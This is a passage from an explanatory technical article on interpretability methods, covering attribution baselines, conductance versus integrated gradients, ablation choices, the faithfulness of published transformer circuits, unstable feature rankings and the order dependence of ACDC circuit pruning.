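Whether integrated gradients is more equitable than the Shapley value depends on which inputs can occur. If x and y are switches that are always 0 or 1, xy² and xy are equal on all four possible inputs, and the Shapley value gives each switch 1/2 in both cases. Integrated gradients also gives each switch 1/2 for xy, but for xy² it gives 1/3 to x and 2/3 to y. The difference comes entirely from fractional values that the switches never take. If the features do vary continuously, as temperatures do, those intermediate values are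 a legitimate part of the model's behaviour.

For xy², averaging over orders therefore measures what each feature adds when it is switched on in a single step, while the straight-line path measures how the output responds as both features grow together. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method.

### Choosing what counts as absent

If the path stays straight but the baseline for xy² moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the output at the baseline is still 0, so there is still one unit to divide. But x no longer changes along the path, so the factor (x − x′) is zero and x gets nothing. With a baseline of (0, 1), x gets everything. The function, the input and the total are the same for all three baselines.

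Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, but the output is exactly zero for all three of these baselines. They add that a baseline should carry no signal, because an adversarial image (one with tiny changes designed to fool the network) can also score zero for a given label. For image models they suggest a black image. They acknowledge that pure noise would satisfy the same requirement, but choose black for the practical reason that it may produce cleaner pictures of edges.

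A black baseline has the same effect as moving x′ to 1 in the example. Any pixel that is black in the input gets a score of zero, no matter how much the network relies on it being black. This matters for any object that a network recognises by its dark parts.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set the vector that represents each word to zero. They note that this is not a valid input to the network, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so zero is a natural limit as words become less important.

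Shapley methods for text usually replace removed words with other words. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of replacement. Random replacements come from the dataset without regard to the rest of the sentence, which can produce incoherent text. Conditional replacements fit the words that remain. Interventional replacements follow the causal structure of the data, which analysts rarely know.

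A conditional replacement can fit the sentence and still introduce evidence of its own. Lu explains a BERT classifier's judgement that the review "plot is fun but confusing" is negative. One sampled replacement for "plot" and "confusing" produces "practice is fun but brief", which the classifier gives a 0.51 probability of being negative. Restoring "plot" lowers that probability to 0.03. Here "plot" appears to count strongly against a negative verdict, although Lu's reference ranking places it second among the words supporting that verdict. Both random and conditional replacements often ranked "plot" and "but" wrongly.

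Lu proposes favouring replacements that contain no information about the label, so that the classifier's prediction given the replacement equals its prediction without any information. This is a reasonable definition of absence, but there are others, and the example doesn't establish that this one is right. Language researchers had proposed several candidates for the reference ranking, and the one used is the one that did best on a quantitative test.

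### Scoring edges inside the network

Circuit researchers also use integrated gradients to score edges, with the corrupted prompt x₀ as the baseline and the clean prompt x₁ as the input. Patching needs a separate run for each edge, whereas gradients can score all edges together. EAP-IG, a widely used method of this kind, moves the prompt's representation in a straight line from x₀ to x₁ and averages the gradients along the way.

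A new problem arises because the activation on an internal edge does not usually move in a straight line or at a constant speed, even when the input does. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compare two ways of dealing with this. Let M be the number that measures the model's behaviour and a be one component of an edge's activation. Divide the input's path into K equal steps, and let xᵏ and aᵏ be the input and the activation after k steps. Integrated gradients scores the component as

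IG(a) = [(aᴷ − a⁰)/K] Σₖ ∂M(xᵏ)/∂a

and conductance scores it as

Cond(a) = Σₖ [∂M(xᵏ)/∂a] (aᵏ⁺¹ − aᵏ)

with both sums running from k = 0 to K − 1. The score of an edge is the sum over its components. The two formulas use the same gradients but weight them differently. Integrated gradients gives every step an equal share of the activation's total change, while conductance weights each step by how far the activation actually moved in it. If the activation moves at a constant rate, the two scores are equal.

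Wu and colleagues compare conductance and integrated gradients on models whose output is a sum of separate branches, so patching one branch with its corrupted value changes the output by exactly the change in that branch. A scoring method preserves additive order if, whenever patching one branch has a larger effect than patching another, the first branch also gets a larger absolute score. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance has this property and integrated gradients does not.

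The proof for conductance is short. In a sum, a branch's gradient does not depend on the other branches, so integrating it over the activation's actual movement gives exactly the branch's change in output. For integrated gradients, a single counterexample is enough. An input x moves from 0 to 3 and feeds two branches. The activation on the first branch moves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and the output ignores it during the fast stretch:

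| Stretch of x | Gradient | Movement of the activation (weight in conductance) | Equal share (weight in integrated gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 5/9 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Score | | 2/3 | 10/9 |

The first branch actually changes the output by 2/3. The other branch moves steadily and changes it by 1, and both methods give it a score of 1. Conductance ranks the branches correctly, and integrated gradients reverses them. (The integrated-gradients scores printed in the paper are 10/3 and 3 because the calculation omits a factor of 1/3 from both, which does not affect the reversal.) The integrated-gradients scores sum to 19/9, but the output changes by 5/3, so the completeness that holds for input features does not extend to internal edges.

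This is a good reason to prefer conductance, since there is no benefit in assuming, as integrated gradients does, that an activation moves evenly when it doesn't. But the theorem covers only sums of branches. Transformers add the outputs of their components, but later layers transform the sum nonlinearly, so the score of an edge again depends on the path. Conductance can also miss effects in networks with hard cut-offs, because it doesn't account for sudden jumps in the output.

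Wu and colleagues found that conductance made circuits at least as stable when they resampled the prompts, but did not consistently make them more faithful. They suggest that faithfulness did not consistently improve because testing a circuit fixes every edge outside it at its corrupted value, so the remaining activations no longer follow the paths along which the method scored them.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

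Ablation has no path, but it still needs a replacement value. This can be zero, the mean activation, an activation from another prompt (resample ablation), or the constant that reduces the model's performance least (optimal ablation).

These can differ widely, as a small example shows. Suppose a component's activation a is 9 on half the prompts and 11 on the other half. One later component computes a − 10, so its output differs between the two kinds of prompt. Another computes |a − 10|, which is 1 on every prompt. The table gives the average squared error that each replacement causes in the two outputs.

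| Replacement for a | Error in a − 10 | Error in the distance from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 81 |
| Mean (10) | 1 | 1 |
| Value from a random prompt | 2 | 0 |
| Value from a prompt of the other kind | 4 | 0 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0 |

Zero ablation produces large errors in both columns, mainly because it removes the part of the activation that is constant across prompts. Mean ablation keeps the constant part but sets a to 10, a value that never occurs, so it shows an effect in the last column, where the difference between prompts does not matter.

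Resampling always uses a value that the component produces, so it finds no effect there. In the other column, it does more damage than the mean because it supplies a wrong signal instead of no signal. The best constant never does more damage than zero or the mean, but it has to be optimised for each component, and it depends on how damage is measured. In the last column, 9 and 11 tie for best.

The mean also depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over prompts for one task keeps what those prompts share, such as their grammar and the type of word that comes next. An average over general text would also remove much of this shared information.

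### Three published circuits tested again

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices affected published results. They list six choices that define an ablation test:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads and MLPs, neurons, or learned features |
| Component | A node, an edge, or a whole path from input to output |
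| Value | Zero, noise, the mean, or another prompt's activation |
| Token positions | Every position in the prompt, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Put corrupted values into a clean run, or clean values into a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit itself, or everything outside it |

They reviewed seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The direction and the set together determine what the test measures. Corrupting everything outside the circuit during a clean run ensures that information about the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. Restoring the circuit's clean values during a corrupted run also tests whether the circuit is sufficient, but it lets that information travel along edges outside the circuit.

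Miller and colleagues then retested three circuits. The best known is for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The measure is the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, before it turns scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit in GPT-2 Small in 2023, reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by mean-ablating whole nodes.

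When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median rose well above 100%, meaning the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Resample ablation gave lower figures than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those the circuit specifies, also lowered the figures.

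The method of averaging over prompts also affected the results. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gives much higher results. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 102%, while averaging the percentages (90% and 200%) gives 145%. In the real data, a few prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands.

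The docstring circuit, in a small four-layer model, predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. Heimersheim and Janiak tested it by resampling nodes. When edges were ablated instead, the circuit scored far better under mean ablation than under resampling. Restricting the circuit to the token positions that Heimersheim and Janiak specified also changed the scores greatly, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the model does significant computation at other positions.

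The third circuit, in the language model Pythia 2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. It never gave the right answer under resample ablation. However, resampling itself pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport. Resampling the entire model leaves 0% accuracy, while mean-ablating it leaves 33%, the same as guessing. Miller and colleagues add that the original researchers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so the result does not refute them.

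### Compiled models

Nobody knows for certain what the correct circuit in a trained model is, so Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose weights a program called Tracr had compiled from known algorithms. One computes the proportion of letters so far that are "x", and the other reverses a list. The researchers used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well ACDC separated the edges in the reference circuit from all other edges. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random guessing would give about 0.5. They drew the curve pessimistically, so a value below 0.5 does not necessarily mean that ACDC did worse than guessing.

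| Task | AUC with corrupted activations | AUC with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" (compiled) | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reversing a list (compiled) | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 |

ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero when it used zero ablation, but did poorly when it used corrupted activations, which Conmy and colleagues generally prefer. Corrupted activations worked better than zero ablation on the three language tasks, where the reference circuits came from earlier research.

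Miller and colleagues reply that the reference circuits for the compiled models contained the edges needed under zero ablation, while the search used resampling. In the proportion model, one edge from the input carries only the position of each letter. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling preserves this information and the edge appears unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it and the edge appears essential. When they redefined the correct circuits as the edges needed under resampling, ACDC and two other search methods recovered them perfectly. They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". Zero ablation suits someone who wants the circuit to include the recognition of positions, while resampling suits someone who takes positions for granted.

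### How much the reply explains

The results on the language tasks fit this reply well. The three reference circuits were found with mean or resample ablation, and ACDC's circuits matched them better when it used corrupted activations. In all five rows of the table, the search does best when its ablation resembles the one behind the reference circuit.

The missing edge may not explain the low scores on the compiled models. Conmy and colleagues write that they randomised the positional information in their corrupted inputs, because otherwise ACDC would not recover components that depend only on position. If they did this in the runs behind the table, resampling would have destroyed the positional information too, so the missing edge could not be the cause. The retest shows that matching the ablations is enough for perfect recovery, but it doesn't fully establish why the original scores were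 low.

The reply also accounts for the sports result, since a model with no information is expected to score 33% and one with misleading information 0%. It is much less useful for the other changes that Miller and colleagues made to the IOI test. Replacing nodes with edges did not change the question, because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges, and Miller and colleagues say that such a circuit should be tested on edges. The 87% therefore came from a test that did not match the claim, and the figure above 100% is better evidence about the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.

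Sampling error accounts for another part of the movement. The IOI circuit's measured faithfulness kept rising as more prompts went into the mean, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per template. A mean over seven prompts estimates the same quantity as a mean over more prompts, but with more noise.

Wu and colleagues show that the extreme percentages on single prompts tend to occur where the full model barely prefers either answer, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. They recommend averaging over prompts before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, partly because this gives such prompts less influence.

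The metric used to judge edges can matter as much as the ablation. In the table, ACDC judged edges in the language tasks by KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. When Conmy and colleagues kept the corrupted activations but had ACDC maximise performance on the task, its AUC for greater-than fell from 0.853 to 0.461, a larger change than switching to zeros caused on any of the three language tasks. They warn that such a search can find a circuit that performs the task more strongly than the full model does, and such a circuit describes the model poorly under any ablation.

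## Ties, near-ties and cut-offs

Two items are exactly tied if their true scores, the ones that unlimited data would give, are equal. They are in a near-tie if their true scores differ only slightly compared with the noise in estimating the difference. Most attribution and circuit-discovery methods end by ranking scores or applying a cut-off, and both kinds of tie make the result partly arbitrary.

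### How software breaks ties

Duplicate input features tie when a model uses them interchangeably, as max(x1, x2) does when both inputs are 1. Two attention heads with identical weights also tie, because removing either has the same effect. Zero is probably the most common tied score. A feature scores zero if a decision tree never splits on it, and an edge scores zero under patching if it carries the same activation on the clean and corrupted prompts. If an analyst asks for the 200 highest-scoring edges and only 150 score above zero, the last 50 will be edges with no measured effect.

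When items tie at the cut-off, the way the program sorts them determines which are selected. Python's built-in sort leaves tied items in their original order, so sorting from highest to lowest favours the item listed first. Sorting from lowest to highest and reading from the end, which is also common, favours the item listed last. The default sort in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, does not guarantee the order of tied items, and none of these methods warns the user about a tie.

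Rounding can also break a tie. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, but 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 comes to 0.6. Two components that have the same three effects, but on different prompts, can therefore get different totals because the effects are added in a different order. A ranking will then put one above the other.

With a cut-off, such small differences decide which components are included. Suppose four components score 0.90, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.39, and the rule keeps the top two. The circuit then includes the component at 0.41 but not the one at 0.40, and a reader who sees only the circuit cannot tell how close they were. A threshold at least treats exactly tied items alike, if the program computes their scores exactly. But an item whose true score is near the threshold will fall above it in some samples and below it in others.

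### The chance that two scores swap

Suppose an analyst scores two components on each of n prompts and ranks them by their averages. Let d be the true gap between them and s the standard deviation of the per-prompt difference. The average difference over n independent prompts has mean d and standard deviation s/√n. For large n it is approximately normal, so the chance that it comes out negative, which puts the components in the wrong order, is

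P(swap) ≈ Φ(−d√n/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With d = 0.02 and s = 0.2, 100 prompts give Φ(−1), or about 16%, and 400 prompts give Φ(−2), or 2.3%.

| Prompts | Gap 0.02 | Gap 0.005 | Gap 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 45% | 50% |
| 100 | 16% | 40% | 50% |
| 400 | 2.3% | 31% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 0.003% | 16% | 50% |

A gap one quarter as large requires 16 times as many prompts. But if the gap is zero, n drops out of the formula, and the two orders are equally likely however many prompts are used, as they were for the tied players A and B in the Shapley game.

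The table gives the chance that one analysis has the order wrong. Two independent analyses disagree more often than that, because either can be wrong. If each has a 16% chance of error, they disagree 27% of the time. A long ranking also contains many close pairs. With ten independent pairs like the one above, an analysis of 100 prompts gets all ten in the right order only 18% of the time.

The relevant s is the standard deviation of the difference, which can be much smaller than that of either score. If each component's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the two effects have a correlation of 0.92 across prompts, s is 0.2. Scoring the components on separate sets of 100 prompts would remove this correlation and raise the chance of a swap from 16% to 39%.

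In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) ranked the features of a bicycle-rental model by their average absolute SHAP scores over samples of 50 observations. Across 1,000 samples, with the model unchanged, one ranking appeared 69.4% of the time and another, with the month and the working-day indicator swapped, appeared 29.1% of the time.

A finite sample can show that the gap between two features is probably smaller than some amount, but it can't prove that they are exactly tied. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) describes algorithms that keep sampling until they can verify the top features at a chosen error rate. The sample size they need grows as one over the square of the gap, so no sample is large enough for an exact tie. The algorithms therefore have a sampling limit, and return "Failed to verify" if they reach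 it.

### Why correlated features resist ranking

So far the model has been fixed, but retraining it can also reverse a ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that if features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Each model f gives feature j a non-negative importance φⱼ(f), such as the average size of its SHAP scores. The theorem uses the three terms as follows:

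- Faithful: the ranking puts j above k whenever the model being explained gives j the higher importance. (This is different from the faithfulness of a circuit.)
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could have produced.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (Completeness for integrated gradients is unrelated.)

The proof needs one premise, the Rashomon property, whose name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It holds if, for any two features in the same correlated group, one model gives j the higher importance and another gives it to k. The argument then takes four steps:

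1. Take two such models, f, which favours j, and f′, which favours k.
2. A complete ranking must put one of the features first. Suppose it is j.
3. A stable ranking must then put j first for f′ as well.
4. A faithful ranking must put k first for f′, which is a contradiction.

If the ranking puts k first instead, the contradiction arises with f.

Suppose features j and k play identical roles in the data, so that exchanging them leaves the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes unchanged. If a model gives j more importance than k, swapping its two inputs produces a model that predicts equally well on average but gives k more importance than j. If the training procedure also treats the features alike, it is as likely to produce one model as the other, so the two rankings are equally likely.

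This argument relies on symmetry, not correlation, so two uncorrelated features with identical roles can also swap. Correlation lets models shift their reliance from one feature to the other with little loss of accuracy. The paper's experiments confirm that correlation without similar importance is not enough to make a ranking unstable.

### What happened when the models were retrained

Most of the experiments use XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers trained 50 XGBoost models with different training seeds on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Two measurements of cell nucleus size, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped at a rate of 48%, close to the 50% that coin tosses would give. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly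 different importance, and flipped at a rate of only 2%. In a loan dataset, three correlated pairs of features, one with a correlation of 0.86, did not flip often enough to count as unstable.

Each training seed in the main breast cancer experiment also changed which patients were in the test set. With a fixed test set, the share of pairs that flipped more than 10% of the time fell from 37% to 23%. Neural networks trained on the same data were less stable, with 87% of pairs flipping that often. Sampling error in KernelSHAP explains little of this, since rerunning it on a single network with different background samples made only 11% of pairs unstable.

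The paper also surveys 77 public datasets, with 20 XGBoost models for each. In 52 of them (68%), at least one correlated pair was unstable, meaning that three or more of the 20 models ordered it differently from the majority. The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But a fairly stable pair can also look unstable. The paper calculates that a pair that truly flips 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. A dataset with ten such pairs would count as unstable more than half the time if the pairs were independent.

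Tie-breaking alone can change these rates. In the paper's simplified model of boosting, the feature that the first tree uses from a correlated group gets the group's highest score, and the others tie exactly. In a group of five, two models rank a given pair of features in opposite orders 8% of the time, and in most other cases at least one model ties the pair. Breaking ties at random raises disagreement to 50%. Breaking them by column order would give 32%, and the feature in the earlier column would rank higher 80% of the time, an advantage unrelated to the data.

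### Which premise to give up

An analyst who only wants to explain one deployed model can give up stability. The ranking is then a fact about that model, and the theorem is no objection to it. The ranking is misleading if someone treats it as a fact about the data or expects it to stay the same after retraining.

An analyst who gives up faithfulness to individual models uses one feature order for all of them. If two features are symmetric, either order will be wrong for half of the models.

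The theorem also fails without the Rashomon property. The property can fail when the features differ enough in importance, although the paper does not settle how much is enough. For two features with a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, it reports a flip rate of 48% in one experiment and zero in another. The property can also fail when training is deterministic. XGBoost gives identical rankings for every training seed if it uses all rows and columns for every tree, but the tie is still there and is only being broken the same way each time. When the researchers kept the training seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs became unstable.

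The paper recommends giving up completeness. Its method, DASH, averages each feature's importance over M independently trained models and reports features as tied if the average doesn't separate them. The swap formula applies again, with models in place of prompts. For worst perimeter and worst area, the gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, so reducing the chance of a swap to 5% takes about 120 models. The paper reports a flip rate of 29.8% with averages of 25 models and zero with averages of 50, where the formula predicts about 14%. Only 50 models were available, however, so every average of 50 may have used the same ones.

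The paper proves that symmetric features get equal averages only if each dominates in the same number of models, which random training seeds do not guarantee. Otherwise their averages will differ slightly, and sorting them will put the symmetric features in an arbitrary order. The analyst still needs a rule for which differences to ignore.

### Ranking only what the evidence separates

A partial order is a ranking that may leave some pairs unordered. Neuhof and Benjamini build one by comparing every pair of features with a paired t-test on the difference in scores, correcting for the number of tests, and keeping only the orderings that pass. Each feature then has a range of possible ranks. Its best rank is one more than the number of features shown to be above it, and its worst is the total number of features minus the number shown to be below it. With a 95% confidence level, all the ranges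 contain the true ranks at least 95% of the time.

Suppose five components have average scores of 0.50, 0.42, 0.40, 0.39 and 0.20 over 100 prompts, and s is 0.2 for every pair. The standard error of each difference is 0.02, and after correction for 20 one-sided tests, a difference must be at least about 0.055 to pass.

| Component | Average score | Possible ranks, 100 prompts | Possible ranks, 1,600 prompts |
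|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.42 | 2–4 | 2 |
| C | 0.40 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
| D | 0.39 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
| E | 0.20 | 5 | 5 |

The last column assumes that the averages stay the same with 1,600 prompts, which reduce the standard error to 0.005. An ordinary top-two rule returns A and B in both cases. Neuhof and Benjamini's rule returns every item that could be in the top two: A, B, C and D after 100 prompts, and A and B after 1,600. Its list can be longer than the user asked for, but with 95% confidence it includes every item that belongs in the top two.

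Testing every pair is wasteful if the user only cares about the top of the list. Goldwasser and Hooker test whether the highest-scoring feature really is the highest, then whether the next one beats all those below it, and so on until a test fails. This usually verifies more ranks than Neuhof and Benjamini's approach, but it can still verify few. On a credit dataset with 20 features, at a 5% error rate, their test could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

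An analyst who keeps drawing samples until an ordinary test passes will make too many errors, because each repeat of the test is another chance of a false positive. One of Goldwasser and Hooker's algorithms avoids this by using a stricter test that remains valid however often it is applied. Another discards the samples behind a failed comparison and draws new ones. In the experiments where the algorithms finished within their budgets, the error rates stayed within the chosen limits.

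### Consensus across equally good models

These tests measure sampling noise but don't show whether another model would rank the features differently. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) considers every model of a given type whose error is below a chosen tolerance. It ranks one feature above another only if all of these models agree, and leaves out any feature whose contribution is positive in some models and negative in others.

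In the paper's opening example, two features, x₁ and x₂, have identical roles, a third, x₃, matters less, and a fourth, x₄, has no effect. Of five neural networks trained on the data, four ranked x₂ above x₁, so averaging the scores or the ranks puts x₂ first. The other network had the second-lowest test error of the five. The partial order puts both x₁ and x₂ above x₃, leaves them unordered relative to each other and omits x₄, which fits how the data were made.

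Another example concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Laberge and colleagues trained models to imitate its scores and asked why a 22-year-old Black defendant scored higher than a 54-year-old white defendant with more prior offences. In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the difference. Among models with a loss up to 2% higher, some gave race a contribution in the opposite direction, but all ranked age as the most important feature. The researchers caution that their models are stand-ins with seven inputs, whereas COMPAS uses 137.

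The method does not rank a pair of features if even one model in 1,000 disagrees with the rest. This may seem too strict, but Laberge and colleagues reply that the dissenting model is still a good one by the analyst's own standard. They also point out that majority opinion can be circular. If three models rank three features A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A.

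The reply is right if the claim is about all good models, but less convincing if it is about what training usually produces. For a gap of three standard deviations, the swap formula implies that retraining reverses a pair about once in 740 runs. A set of 1,000 models will then probably include at least one that reverses the pair, which will make the pair look the same as an exact tie. Examining more models can only remove orderings from a consensus, whereas collecting more data adds orderings to Neuhof and Benjamini's partial order.

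Small sets of models have the opposite problem, because they can agree by chance. Five independently trained models will all rank two exactly tied features in the same order one time in 16. Laberge and colleagues avoid this for some types of model, such as linear regression, by calculating the extremes over the whole set instead of sampling from it, but they doubt this is realistic for neural networks. The tolerance is also a cut-off, and they acknowledge there is no clear way to set it.

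### When a user needs a full ranking

Partial orders can leave out a lot. For a model predicting income from census data, the tolerance Laberge and colleagues chose kept 54% of the possible statements about the signs and order of contributions. Some users also have to act on a single answer. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons, and a geneticist may have the budget to study only one gene.

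A full ranking meets this need only if its order means something. *The Attribution Impossibility* simulates loan decisions using 25 XGBoost models and five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus. Of 6,602 rejected applicants, 43.2% would have received a different main reason for rejection depending on which model the lender used. The paper suggests naming tied features jointly as the main reasons. This would be more accurate, but it might leave applicants unsure which feature to change.

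The geneticist can choose between tied genes on other grounds, such as the cost of the experiment or existing knowledge of the biology. Laberge and colleagues recommend using background knowledge in this way. Needing to choose one gene is a good reason for a tie-breaking rule, but it is not evidence that the chosen gene matters more.

The objection is strongest for circuits, because a faithfulness test needs a definite set of edges. If two edges are tied for the last place, an analyst can test both versions of the circuit. But if 20 edges are tied for the last ten places, there are 184,756 versions. Including all 20 avoids the choice but makes the circuit ten edges larger than the rule allows.

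## Removing connections one at a time

An analyst who ranks edges by score has to decide what to do about ties. ACDC, the search algorithm that found the 68-edge circuit for the sentence about the war, tests edges one at a time instead of ranking them, and deletes each unnecessary edge before testing the next.

### The algorithm, step by step

The user supplies the model's computational graph G, a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt and a threshold τ. The algorithm keeps a current circuit H throughout the search. To run H, it gives the model a clean prompt but overwrites every edge outside H with that edge's activation on the corrupted prompt. D(H) is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, averaged over the prompts, so lower is better. Conmy and colleagues define the search as follows:

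1. Set H equal to G. The circuit is still the whole model, so D(H) = 0.
2. Sort the nodes in reverse topological order. The output comes first, and every node comes before the nodes that feed into it.
3. Take the next node v and go through its parents, which are the nodes with an edge into v.
4. For each parent w, remove the edge w→v from H to get a trial circuit H′.
5. If D(H′) − D(H) < τ, replace H with H′. Otherwise, put the edge back.
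6. After the last node, return H.

The algorithm never restores a deleted edge. Step 5 compares the trial circuit with the current circuit, not the full model, so the result for an edge can depend on which edges the algorithm has already deleted. Each test measures an edge's contribution at one position in one order, like a row in the table for the three-player game.

A decision near the output can also determine many later ones. If a node loses all its outgoing edges, it can no longer affect the output. Removing any of its incoming edges then doesn't increase the divergence, so the algorithm deletes them all.

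### How small increases add up

The threshold limits the increase from each deletion but not the total. Because D(H) starts at 0, the final divergence is the sum of all the changes the algorithm accepted. After m deletions, the only guarantee is that it is below mτ. Conmy and colleagues' results for the docstring task, in a model with 1,377 edges, show how weak this guarantee is:

| Threshold | Edges kept | Limit on final divergence | Reported divergence | Mean logit difference |
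|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | – | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.005 | 258 | 5.6 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.095 | 34 | 128 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

At the higher threshold, the final divergence is about 13 times the maximum increase allowed for a single deletion, and the circuit on average gives wrong variable names higher logits than the right one. A 37-edge circuit which did not come from ACDC does about as badly, with a divergence of 1.1 and a logit difference of −1.6. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed it from Heimersheim and Janiak's description.

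Order matters even among edges that are not substitutes for one another, because the effects of removing them accumulate. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the model's logits. Suppose ten edges each push the logits by the same small amount in the same direction, and removing any one of them raises the divergence to 0.001. Removing two then raises it to 0.004, and removing three raises it to 0.009. The first six removals increase the divergence by 0.001, 0.003, 0.005, 0.007, 0.009 and 0.011. If the algorithm deletes an edge only when the increase is below 0.01, it deletes the first five edges it tests and keeps the other five. All ten edges are equally important, so the testing order alone determines which of the 252 possible sets of five it keeps.

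### The order of a node's parents

Conmy and colleagues usually go through a node's parents from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. They go through the heads in increasing order instead for the induction task, in which a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". They studied this task in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and 305 edges, looking for circuits with few edges and a low divergence. They report that the increasing order was important for better results, but give no figures for the opposite order. If they chose the order by its results, this gave ACDC a small advantage in their comparison with other methods.

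Conmy and colleagues found a further source of order dependence when they replaced KL divergence with the logit difference. KL divergence is never negative, but a circuit's logit difference can be above or below the full model's, which is 3.55 on the IOI task. Suppose a rule deletes an edge unless this moves the circuit's logit difference further from 3.55, and a particular edge adds 1 to the logit difference. If the circuit's logit difference is 5, deleting the edge brings it to 4, which is closer to 3.55, so the rule deletes the edge. If it is 3, deleting the edge would bring it to 2, which is further away, so the rule keeps the edge. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. Conmy and colleagues warn that matching the model's logit difference makes runs inconsistent and increases the dependence on parent order.

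O'Neill and Bui (2024) adapted ACDC's code for a rival method in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*. They also write that the parent order (reversed, random or by index) significantly affects how well ACDC identifies circuits.

### From one OR gate to a thousand circuits

Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer to show what happens when either of two inputs is enough. It has one layer with two heads, which output x = 1 and y = 1, and an MLP that computes

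1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

This is an OR gate, and with both inputs at 1 it behaves like the max example. The correct circuit includes both heads by construction, but ACDC deletes the first input it tests and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues say the toy case has many easy fixes, but they think researchers should prioritize real language models, where it is less clear which fixes would help.

A large model could contain many such gates. Suppose a task depends on s indispensable edges and k pairs of interchangeable edges. The model needs one edge from each pair, either will do, and the pairs do not affect one another. Greedy pruning always returns s + k edges, but it can return 2ᵏ different circuits. If two runs keep the same edge in m of the pairs, their Jaccard index is

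J = (s + m) / (s + 2k − m)

With s = k = 10, there are 1,024 possible circuits of 20 edges each, all equally faithful. Two random orders agree on half the pairs on average. With m = 5, the two circuits share 15 of the 25 edges that appear in either, so J = 0.6. J can be as low as 0.33, and the chance that two runs return the same circuit is 1 in 1,024. Over many runs, the set of edges found in every run shrinks to the 10 indispensable ones, and the set found in at least one run grows to 30.

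The overlap falls further, even with the same ten arbitrary choices, if each interchangeable edge carries the output of three upstream edges that serve no other purpose. Deleting the interchangeable edge then removes the other three as well. Each circuit has 50 edges, and two runs that agree on half the pairs share 30 of the 70 edges found in either circuit, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.43.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

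Redundancy in real models is often less symmetrical. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier findings. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that do little in normal operation but supply the right name when researchers ablate the heads that usually do so. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated an important attention head or layer, another component took over its function, which they called the Hydra effect.

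Such compensation makes single ablations understate a component's importance. Suppose a primary head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 2 only when the primary head is removed. Ablating the primary head then lowers the logit difference by only 1.

| Heads removed | Contribution that remains | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| Backup only | 3 | 0 |
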